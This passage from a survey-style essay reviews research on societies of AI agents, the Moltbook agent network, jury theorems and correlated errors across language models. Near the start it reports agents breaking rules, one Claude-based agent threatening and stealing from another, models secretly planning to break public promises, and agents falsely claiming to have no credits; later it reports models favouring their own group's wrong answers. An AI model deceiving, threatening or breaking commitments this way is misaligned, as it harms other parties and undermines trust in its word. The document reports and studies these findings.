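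Whether agents followed a rule also depended on their neighbours. Grok agents broke the prohibitions in 4.6% of their actions in their own town, but in 0.4% in the mixed one. Kade, an agent running on Claude, committed no crimes in the Claude town. In the mixed town, after a Gemini agent had burned down its home twice, Kade threatened that agent and then stole from it twice.

### Agreeing to a rule and following it

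Agents may also break agreements that they could easily keep. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six games, including a public goods game. Each model saw which action it and the other players had publicly announced, then chose an action in private. On average, the models departed from their announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, mostly without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. However, the researchers had assigned the announcements, and a model might take a promise of its own more seriously.

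In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the departures from the announcement were already in the private plan. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and almost never keep its word in another. Models also differed in whether they treated an announcement as binding. In a group of different models, some agents may therefore treat a unanimous vote as a commitment while others give it very little weight.

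One remedy is to have the simulation enforce the rules that agents agree on. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had five agents share a fishery and write laws as short computer programs. If a majority approved a law, the simulation ran it every round, so no agent could ignore it. When fish were plentiful, 75.0% of communities with laws lasted all twelve rounds without starvation, compared with 52.5% of those without, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. When the fishery could not feed all five agents, the figures were 2.5% with laws and zero without.

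Once compliance was guaranteed, the vote became the main obstacle. Agents often proposed expelling a member to save the rest, but they passed only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named the victim. Rehm then put the same expulsion law to agents in different forms. They approved it 8.3% of the time when the preview named the agent who would have to leave at once, and 54.7% of the time when the expulsion would happen later and the preview named nobody. Most voters had understood the second version, since two-thirds mentioned the removal when they explained their vote.

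A vote for a rule is thus weak evidence that agents hold the value behind it, which is a problem if developers want to use such agreements as training data. The Claude town's 32 new articles record what its agents approved. A model trained on them might learn to write and endorse similar rules but still falsely claim to have no credits.

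## Moltbook, a social network of AI agents

Moltbook is a public website to which thousands of people have sent their own agents since January 2026, whereas researchers assembled every group described so far for an experiment. It works like Reddit. Agents write posts in topic-based communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down. People are supposed only to watch. Votes add to an agent's karma, a running score of its popularity.

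### How an agent takes part

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how agents take part in Moltbook. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on its owner's computer. The owner adds a set of instructions for Moltbook, confirms an email address and posts a verification message on X. The agent then downloads a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and works through it, which may involve reading the feed, commenting or posting.

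The site's operators therefore send every agent part of its prompt. What an agent does on Moltbook may come from that checklist, its owner's instructions, the model's training or other agents' posts, and only the last is social influence. The site's instructions, rather than the agents' own preferences, may explain why one community, m/general, holds 63.4% of all posts. In all 41 archived versions of the site's instruction files, the posting examples use "general" as the destination.

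### People, scripts and spam

People were behind more of the activity than the early publicity suggested. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that the site's database was open to anyone and that 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents. Fortune (2026) quotes a Wiz researcher who wrote that the site had no way to check whether an agent "was actually AI or just a human with a script". Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that never existed. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that people also staged a famous post in which an agent seemed to call for a secret language.

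Zerhoudi and colleagues disagree with Wiz about how many agents each person ran. They found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, nearly all with a single agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 71% of those accounts had a default picture and no description, so one person could have opened many of them.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that only about 185,000 agents ever posted or commented. They argue there was far too much activity for people to have steered each interaction. That makes it unlikely that people typed most of the messages, but it doesn't rule out simple scripts. Spam bots left roughly ten million comments, about half the dataset's total, on fewer than 1% of posts.

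Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March 2026 and took on its team, as Bloomberg reported in *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). By 6 October, agents had written 4.2 million posts and were adding about 10,000 a day, but only a few tens of new agents became active each day. Weekly active agents had peaked near 124,000 during the launch and had since fallen by more than 90%.

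### Adaptation, tested against chance

Three studies of the site's first weeks reach conflicting conclusions: *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), and the study by Zerhoudi and colleagues.

| Study | Period, from the launch on 27 January | Posts | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | To 8 February | 290,251 | Agents hardly adapt to one another |
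| Feng and colleagues | To 28 February | 1,044,201 | Agents adopt community norms, enforce them and respond to rewards |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | To 9 March | 1,312,238 | The site looks like a social network but produces little social behaviour |

Li and colleagues define AI socialisation as a change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction in an AI-only society, beyond any change that would have happened anyway. An agent that drifts to new topics by itself, or writes about a news event because everyone is doing so, has not been socialised.

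To test for this, they converted posts into embeddings and measured how far apart they were. In the test of feedback, they took ten consecutive posts by one agent, picked out the three with the best scores and the three with the worst, and looked at the agent's next ten posts. They then calculated

net progress = change in distance from the unpopular posts − change in distance from the popular posts

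Suppose the distance between the agent's posts and its unpopular posts grows from 0.30 to 0.36, while the distance to its popular ones shrinks from 0.30 to 0.25. Net progress is then 0.06 − (−0.05) = 0.11, a positive value, as one would expect if the agent were learning what others like. Li and colleagues repeated the calculation after randomly shuffling the scores among the posts. The real and shuffled scores gave almost the same results, centred on zero, so there was no sign that agents were learning from votes.

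A second test compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on another agent's post. The agent's posts moved no closer to that post than to a random post from the same day. Li and colleagues also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential members or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one drew valid recommendations, which didn't agree with one another.

The comparisons with chance make this the best-designed of the three studies, but its negative results have limits. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that over half of posts never received an upvote, so many agents had little feedback to learn from. The commenting test used about 20 posts on either side of a comment, but the average agent in *MoltNet* wrote seven posts in a month. The results therefore mostly describe very active agents, which Li and colleagues found to be the least changeable. Embeddings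 also capture a post's subject better than its opinion. They could miss an agent changing its mind about whether Ana should tell her friend, because its posts would still be about infidelity and friendship.

### Look-alike posts and complaints about spam

Feng and colleagues looked for norms in 189 communities with at least 100 posts each. They grouped similar posts within each community and gave a judge model the ten posts closest to the centre of each group. The model identified a clear norm in 47% of the groups, and 130 communities had at least one such group.

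This test is easy to pass because the posts closest to the centre of a group are bound to resemble one another. Feng and colleagues checked the judge on posts from mbc-20, a token-trading scheme in which every post contains the same kind of computer code, and the judge identified them almost perfectly. This shows that the judge can recognise a fixed format, but not that the other groups follow rules about conduct. Most of these patterns are better described as conventions, or simply templates.

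The evidence of enforcement also comes from mbc-20, which accounted for 57% of all posts in the dataset, including 356,389 on 9 February. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, 886 posts discussed the scheme and 305 of them were complaints, such as "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Some complaints came from communities that the spam had not reached.

These complaints are the best sign of a norm on Moltbook, since the agents objected to a breach and didn't just write alike. But there is no evidence that complaining made the spammers stop. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked for penalties and found hardly any, with 19,340 downvotes on posts against 3.2 million upvotes. The agents may also have learned to complain about spam before they joined Moltbook, because people often do so in the text used to train models.

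### Did rewards change the agents?

Feng and colleagues conclude that popularity makes agents post more. They found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated what share of the agent's posts came later. The share was about 60% for the agents with the most karma and fell to about 35% for those in the middle of the ranking.

Chance alone would produce part of this pattern. If an agent has n posts and each is equally likely to be the most popular, the expected share of posts that come after the most popular one is (n − 1)/2n. That is 33% for an agent with three posts, 45% for one with ten and nearly 50% for one with hundreds. Unpopular agents probably have fewer posts, so their share would be lower even if votes had no effect. A share of 60% is higher than chance predicts, but the reason could be that posts from the busy launch period had the largest audience.

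They also report that success makes agents drift from their personas. After an agent's most popular post, the average similarity between its posts and its self-description fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and it fell for 71% of the 9,214 agents they tested. However, the study found a smaller decline over agents' first week, regardless of votes, from 0.509 to 0.476 for posts and comments together. An agent that wrote one popular post and then joined the token rush would also seem to have drifted because of its success. Comparing the fall after each agent's most popular post with the change after a randomly chosen one would show how much of the fall was related to rewards.

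### Fewer conversations than on human networks

When one agent commented on another's post on Moltbook, the other rarely commented in return. Zerhoudi and colleagues put reciprocity at 3.3%, compared with 30–60% in human online communities and 22% on Twitter, although the Twitter figure counts mutual following. Feng and colleagues measured 2.9%. Moltbook authors took part in only 8.6% of the discussions they started, compared with roughly 30–40% on Reddit. The median first comment arrived after 55 seconds, and a classifier found no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and what they replied to. The classifier was trained on human debates, so it may have missed some connections.

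The claim that conversations are flat needs more qualification. In 85.6% of discussions, no comment received a reply, but the median discussion had only two commenters, and the crawler missed some nested comments. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% of discussions with at least 25 comments were completely flat. Replies to replies were common in these larger discussions, though the chains were short and grew little as more agents joined.

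Zerhoudi and colleagues trace much of the agents' behaviour to the site's checklist. A new version from around 1 March had an instruction not to post merely because some time had passed, and the number of posts per day fell by 48%. It also had instructions for agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed and to answer comments on their own posts first, but in the four days of data that followed, the share of posts with upvotes and the share of authors who joined their own discussions both fell slightly.

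Another of their examples is weaker than it looks. Cryptocurrency promotion in m/general fell by 83% after the site banned it there on 14 February, but its share of the community's posts only went from 40.5% to 35.7%, so all other posts fell by about 79% over the same period. The ban can explain only a small part of the drop.

### How the findings fit together

Some of the disagreement comes from the dates the studies cover. Li and colleagues' data end on 8 February, the day before a surge of token posts that supplied much of *MoltNet*'s evidence.

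The studies also measured different properties of communities. Feng and colleagues checked whether a community contains at least one group of similar posts, and most do. Zerhoudi and colleagues checked whether a community keeps to its subject, and 92.5% of the 863 they tested covered nearly every topic. A chess community with a hundred identical greetings among posts on many topics other than chess would count as having a norm in the first study and as incoherent in the second.

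Socialisation can make posts in a community look alike by changing the agents who take part. Posts can also look alike without socialisation, because the agents' models learned the same habits in training or because each agent copies what is on the page.

*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied agents that edited a public wiki and kept no memories from one run to the next. An agent usually chose a word or format about as often as that form already appeared on the page. Each page became consistent within itself but different from the others, as if it had its own local culture, although no agent stayed long enough to acquire one. To separate copying from habit, the study checked how often agents used a form that was absent from the page. They rarely did so with terms coined on the wiki, but did so more often with capitalisation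 and number formats, where the model already had habits.

An experiment could extend this method to detect lasting change. Suppose most posts in one community end with a promise to be honest. Researchers could compare an agent that has spent a month there with a fresh copy that has the same model and instructions. They would ask each to write new posts, both with and without seeing the community's page.

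| Cause of the pattern | Fresh copy, no page | Fresh copy, community's page | Experienced agent, no page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared training or instructions | Makes the promise | Makes the promise | Makes the promise |
| Copying from the page | Doesn't | Makes the promise | Doesn't |
| Lasting change through interaction | Doesn't | May or may not | Makes the promise |

The last column is the decisive one, provided that the fresh copy doesn't make the promise unprompted. Moltbook's records contain few natural versions of this test, because 85.6% of agents in *MoltNet* took part in only one community and so never carried its habits to another.

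### What more agents can't supply

If Ana's question appeared on Moltbook and fifty agents told her to speak to her friend, most of them would probably have answered once, without responding to one another. Their agreement would be less impressive than it looked, because the process would be closer to a poll of similar models than to a debate, even with another thousand agents.

Moltbook is good evidence that a large number of agents isn't enough to produce moral consensus. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of long interaction, because few agents interacted for long. Of those with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had gone silent by the end of the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied. Li and colleagues also found that the most influential accounts changed from day to day, so no agent stayed prominent long enough to spread a norm.

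Memory would let an agent bring an objection from one discussion into the next. The studies disagree on how much memory Moltbook's agents have. Li and colleagues list memory as a feature that distinguishes the site from earlier agent societies, but Zerhoudi and colleagues say that agents keep nothing between sessions. Memory alone may not be enough, since an agent can store a conversation and never use it. In the naming game, remembering five interactions was enough for agents to reach agreement, but those agents earned points for matching and had no other task.

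Agents on Moltbook seldom have repeated contact with each other, since reciprocity is around 3%. Repeated contact would give them a reason to answer objections, because they would meet the same critic again, and would let them notice when another agent says one thing and does another.

Li and colleagues take the sudden spread of token posts as a sign that agents coordinate quickly when their actions are tied to incentives. But each account stood to gain tokens for itself, while the posts got in the way of everyone who wanted to read something else. Moral agreement probably needs shared stakes, where an agent that supports a bad rule also has to live with its effects.

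Researchers could test the effects of memory, regular partners and a common resource to protect by randomly assigning copies of one agent to versions of such a site with or without these features. A control group of copies would run for the same month with no contact. Every copy would judge a set of dilemmas in private before and after the month. If the copies with regular partners changed their verdicts in the same direction and the isolated ones didn't, interaction would have changed their moral judgements, though not necessarily for the better.

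## When agreement between models is evidence

If most of eleven models from eleven companies advise Ana to speak to her friend, their agreement seems a better reason to do so than a single model's advice. How much better depends on how often each model is right and whether they are all wrong in the same cases.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the basic result in 1785. A group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one of the options is correct. Each member picks the correct one with the same probability p, which is above one half, and does so independently of the others. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single member is, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. For an odd number of members n, the probability of a correct majority is

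P = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), for all k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n.

| Eleven judges | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Each right 70% of the time, independently | 92% |
| Each right 70% of the time, all sharing one source of error | 70% |
| Each right 40% of the time, independently | 25% |

Judges who share one source of error all make the same mistakes, so on a panel of eleven, ten of the votes add nothing. If judges are right only 40% of the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge, and adding more judges lowers its accuracy further.

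Members of real groups usually share some errors but not all. If the eleven judges follow a common source in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half, the majority is right 81% of the time. Adding more judges could never raise this above 85%.

Independence matters most when the vote is unanimous. If independent judges are each right 70% of the time, and there is no prior reason to favour either option, each vote in the margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 7/3. A vote of 6 to 5 therefore gives the same odds as one judge's opinion, while a vote of 11 to 0 gives odds of about 11,000 to 1. If the judges share one source of error, 11 to 0 gives odds of only 7 to 3.

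Sharing information is enough to break independence. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors all respond to one body of evidence, so misleading evidence can mislead them all. Ana's judges all read the one account she wrote. If she left out that her friend once asked never to be told such a thing, adding more models will not supply that fact.

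In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that larger groups are more reliable, but they attribute the conclusion that huge groups are infallible to unjustified premises. They also see a tension between the theorem's two premises, that judges are independent and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. One can restore independence by considering only cases with the same evidence, but when that evidence is misleading, each judge is probably wrong more often than right.

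### What a correct moral verdict would be

Jury theorems assume that one option is objectively correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the theorems' main metaphysical assumption. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have a correct answer and, if so, what makes it correct.

Moral realists hold that there is a fact about what Ana ought to do, whatever anybody thinks. On this view the theorem applies unchanged, but nobody has the correct answers needed to measure how often a model is right. Nobody can therefore tell a panel whose members are right 40% of the time from one whose members are right 70% of the time.

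For a contractualist, agreement among models is a forecast of what the people affected would accept under fair conditions. Researchers can partly check this forecast by asking those people, whose actual consent also matters in a way that a forecast doesn't. For a relativist, the standard is the norms of Ana's community, which a survey could measure. The same panel of models might predict one community's norms reliably but not another's.

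Expressivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes rather than describe facts. Many still count some attitudes as better than others, such as those a person would keep after learning everything relevant, and that standard could replace truth in the theorem. On a purely procedural view, a group decision is legitimate because of how the group reached it, so agreement is not evidence of anything further. The important question is then whether models have any standing to take part.

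Except on the procedural view, agreement between models is evidence only if the models are good judges by the relevant standard and don't all make the same mistakes. Researchers can check for shared mistakes by testing the models on questions with known answers.

### How often models share their mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing a panel's models with more accurate ones therefore makes the panel's members more competent but less independent.

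Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted this kind of overlap into a number of votes. Nine models from seven model families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted any departure from their majority as an error. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth

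k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, that is 2.18 votes, and no number of additional judges with the same correlation could raise it above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%.

Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since the people who labelled the sentence pairs disagreed about many of them. But people disagree about moral questions too, and models' errors also overlap when the answer is a number. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, a 2026 study of rough numerical estimates, found that 30 estimates from different small models were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

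Mixing companies is not a reliable cure. Two of the most strongly correlated models in Kohli's panel were Claude and Gemini. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why variety can help less than expected. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

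p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 30% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 9% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured within model families, the figure is 16.6%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26, their average across families, reduces it to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 25% has a larger effect, reducing the figure to 13.0%. In their data, pairing models across families changed the rate of shared errors by about one percentage point or less, and whether the rate rose or fell depended on how the researchers read the models' verdicts.

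A vote also can't produce an answer that no member gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Discussion can sometimes overcome this limit, as when Du and colleagues' copies all started out wrong on a problem and still reached the right answer. A designer therefore has to choose between votes, which preserve whatever independence the models have, and discussion, which can find a new answer but makes the final verdicts depend on one another.

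### Shared moral leanings

The evidence about moral questions is harder to interpret. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral cases to human annotators and several models. Pairs of the three leading models gave the same verdict 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 88.1% for pairs of people.

The models' reasons were even more alike. When people and models chose from ten moral principles to explain why an act was wrong, the average Jaccard overlap was 0.69 between leading models and 0.42 between people. It was only 0.35 between people and models, although the leading models matched the human majority's verdict in almost 89% of cases. So the models have something in common that they don't share with people.

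Other results suggest that models agree because they share the same defaults, though they may also agree because they judge well or are more consistent than tired annotators. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models matched human verdicts well where people agreed. Where people were divided, even the best models often defaulted to one verdict, usually that the act was acceptable. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values in their explanations, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common values. A unanimous panel is therefore weak evidence that Ana's question is easy.

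Models also tend to lean the same way politically. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that most models give more weight than a representative sample of American adults to values associated with liberals, and less to those associated with conservatives. The gap grew with the models' capability, although the study used few questions and responses. This lean may be an improvement or a bias, and agreement between models can't show which, because either would produce it.

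### Trusting one's own kind

Discussion can turn this partial overlap into full agreement, and the result can depend on who appears to be speaking. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open models questions with one right answer, along with the same wrong answer from each of seven invented participants. They labelled the participants as members of the model's own group or another group. The groups were AI systems and humans, the model's own family and GPT models, or "Blue" and "Green".

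| Who gives the wrong answer | How often the model adopts it |
|---|---|
| Participants without a group label | 13.3% |
| The model's own group | 16.7% |
| Another group | 7.6% |
| The model's own group, opposed by one correct member of another group | 21.4% |
| Another group, opposed by one correct member of the model's own group | 5.2% |

Models followed a wrong majority of AI systems 17.4% of the time and a wrong human majority 11.8% of the time. The rate for humans did not differ significantly from the rate without labels, so the models favoured other AI systems but didn't reject humans. They were least likely to follow a group labelled with a different, meaningless colour, adopting its answer only 4.2% of the time.

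People in a classic experiment by Solomon Asch went along with a wrong majority about 32% of the time, but only about 5.5% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. Models, by contrast, went along with a wrong majority from their own group more often when a dissenter from another group gave the right answer. Adding one model from another company may therefore not stop a panel from settling on a wrong answer.

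The lower conformity towards other groups doesn't show better judgement either, because every majority in the experiment was wrong and ignoring it always counted as a success. A model with the same tendency might dismiss a correct majority from another company. Asking the models to reason before answering halved conformity to unlabelled participants, to 6.7%, and removed most of the group effects. The models were mostly small and answered factual questions, so labels could have larger or smaller effects on moral verdicts.

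Models will also change an opinion without hearing any argument, as De Marzo and colleagues' experiments showed. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, asked agents in simulated social networks yes-or-no questions on subjects such as green energy. Each agent saw its previous answer and the percentage of its neighbours who disagreed. Again, the chance of switching followed an S-shaped curve as that percentage rose. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when more than 70% of its neighbours disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini switched when only a minority did.

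The direction of the change also mattered. Agents were hard to talk out of a core value they had affirmed, but they easily adopted one they had denied. The pattern was reversed for attitudes, such as a positive feeling towards green energy. A panel asked whether Ana should tell her friend might therefore settle on different advice than a panel asked whether she should stay silent.

### The AI Council

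These results support the objection that any consensus in a simulated society may come from shared training, conformity or the protocol rather than from the merits of the view agreed on. Ariel Sela built the AI Council, described in *Preserving Disagreement*, to test two remedies.

In each deliberation, three agents argue for three policy options over three rounds. Seven evaluators, each assigned a value such as security or efficiency, then read the whole debate and rank the options without seeing one another's rankings. There were 120 deliberations, 60 for each of two scenarios. In 25 of each 60, every agent ran on the same small Mistral model. In the other 35, each evaluator ran on a different model with seven to nine billion parameters.

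The first scenario is about balancing family preservation against child safety. The options are intensive support for families, placing children outside the home, and standard practice with large caseloads. The second is about how cities should make housing affordable, through rent control, looser building rules or public housing. Sela measured how concentrated the evaluators' first choices were, on a scale from zero (an even split) to 100% (all seven agreed).

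| Scenario | One model | Seven models | Seven models, votes weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 70.9% | 46.1% | 40.8% |
| Housing | 46.0% | 22.9% | 26.6% |

Using seven models instead of one reduced the largest bloc from an average of about 5.6 evaluators to 4.5 on child welfare, and from 4.5 to 3.4 on housing. On child welfare, intensive family support won all 25 runs with one model and still won 32 of 35 with seven. It offers families more resources than the other options, so much of the original agreement may have reflected its merits. On housing, public housing won 23 of 25 runs with one model. With seven, rent control won 15 of 35, public housing 12 and looser building rules 3, with 5 ties. Someone who consulted only the one-model panel on housing would have mistaken one model's preference for a consensus of seven perspectives.

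Evaluators who voted at random would average about 29% concentration, so low concentration is not a success in itself. The housing evaluators fell below that level because they consistently favored different options, so their disagreement was not just noise. For example, the evaluator assigned to pragmatism chose public housing in 91% of runs, and the one assigned to performance usually chose looser building rules.

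It is less clear that it came from their values. Three evaluators shared the security perspective but ran on different models, and they behaved quite differently on child welfare. Sela also tested only one model for the single-model baseline, and another model might have produced less agreement.

The second remedy gives more weight to evaluators that stay true to their role. Claude Sonnet 4 read each evaluator's reasoning, without its ranking, and scored from 0 to 1 how well it reflected the assigned value. The program then multiplied the evaluator's votes by that score. On child welfare this lowered concentration, because several evaluators with low scores had sided with the majority. On housing it raised concentration slightly, because the two perspectives with the highest scores both favoured looser building rules. The weighting also changed the overall winner in 19 of the 35 housing runs.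 A check on reasoning quality can therefore decide which policy wins, and Sela sensibly recommends reporting the results with and without the weights.

Earlier versions of the council failed in ways that are relevant to discussion in general. When evaluators saw everyone's criticisms, they switched to whichever option nobody had criticised. A single relevant counter-argument was enough to make them abandon their position. When they instead reread their own reasoning and checked it for consistency, none changed its vote in ten runs. Sela concludes that models of this size either keep their position or give it up entirely. Larger models may weigh arguments better, but the council used none as evaluators.

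### Pooling scores and retraining the outlier

A designer can avoid conformity by combining models' judgements without discussion. In the Moral Machine study, pooled first votes were closer to human preferences than verdicts after debate. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) develops a more elaborate way to pool judgements. Models rated 42,501 everyday dilemmas from Reddit on a scale from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (acceptable), once for each of five approaches to morality, including deontology and utilitarianism.

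The method starts from a guess about how each model scores acceptable and unacceptable cases, then uses the scores to estimate the probability that each case is acceptable. It uses these probabilities to re-estimate how each model scores, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. This corrects for differences in how strictly the models judge. With the values Yuan and colleagues report, a score of 0.5 from the strict GPT-3.5 favours "acceptable" by about 2.7 to 1, while the same score from the more lenient GPT-4o-mini favours "unacceptable" by about 1.6 to 1. The method also gives more weight to models whose scores separate acceptable from unacceptable cases more cleanly.

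Yuan and colleagues tested the method by adding a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. The simple average ended up closest to the fake model, while their method largely ignored it. This is good evidence that the method resists noise, but it doesn't show how the method handles shared error. The method has no answer key, so a model counts as reliable if its scores fit the pattern in the others' scores, even when that pattern comes from a bias most of them share. The formula also multiplies the models' odds together, which is correct only if their errors are independent. Kohli tried an older, related method on the nine-model panel, and at best it closed about a tenth of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

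The second half of the proposal is to change the models that deviate from the consensus. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters agreed least with the consensus on deontology and utilitarianism. Yuan and colleagues made new copies of the tokens for those two words and trained only these copies and a small added output layer to bring the model's scores closer to the consensus. On a scale from 0 to 100, its agreement rose from 37.7 to 59.0 for deontology and from 41.6 to 49.8 for utilitarianism.

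When the panel consisted of four Llama models that agreed poorly with one another, the same training lowered the weakest model's agreement. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that the method does not create a consensus where none exists.

### What correcting a dissenter loses

Yuan and colleagues say they aim for "coherence over correctness", and they distinguish a plausible minority view from a misunderstanding. An old, small model whose deontology scores are almost at odds with every other model's may well have misunderstood the word, and in that case correcting it is no worse than correcting a student's definition. But low agreement triggers the retraining, and agreement is equally low for a model that understands deontology and reaches a different verdict.

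Suppose four models advise Ana to stay silent and a fifth advises her to tell, because her friend is about to buy a house with the man. If the models were independent and each right 70% of the time, the 4 to 1 vote would favour silence by about 13 to 1. If developers then retrain the fifth model to match the others, the vote becomes 5 to 0 and appears to favour silence by about 69 to 1. But the retraining added no information about Ana's case and removed the only objection.

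Dissenting models are sometimes right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer among 15 models was correct for 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Some of the correct minority answers were probably lucky guesses, but training every model towards the majority would remove the informed ones as well. A later check can identify the correct answers in law, but in ethics the dissenter's argument may be the only sign that the majority has missed something.

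### Remedies for artificial agreement

Soffer and colleagues recommend collecting independent verdicts first, then weighing contributions by the evidence they offer and not by claimed credentials. Hiding which model wrote each message would also remove the labels that influenced their models. These steps don't make models with similar training independent. To get independence, a designer should measure how often models make the same mistakes and choose panel members that share few, because different brand names are a poor guide.

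Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one is true. If two models each accept both claims, they share at least one mistake. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were. A moral version of the test could involve asking a panel separately whether Ana ought to tell her friend and whether she may stay silent. A panel that accepts both has contradicted itself on any moral theory, but a panel that consistently gives the wrong answer would pass.

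Where adding more models doesn't help, more varied evidence would. Before either agent sees a verdict, one could ask Ana what her friend has said in the past, and the other could consider the case from the friend's side. Agreement between them would then be stronger evidence because they would no longer be responding to exactly the same account.

*Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* proposes leaving the final decision to the user when agents can't agree. Ana might then read that eight models advise her to tell her friend and three advise against it because the friend may not want to know. She can't tell from the numbers which models are right, but she knows her friend and can find out whether the friend would want to know.
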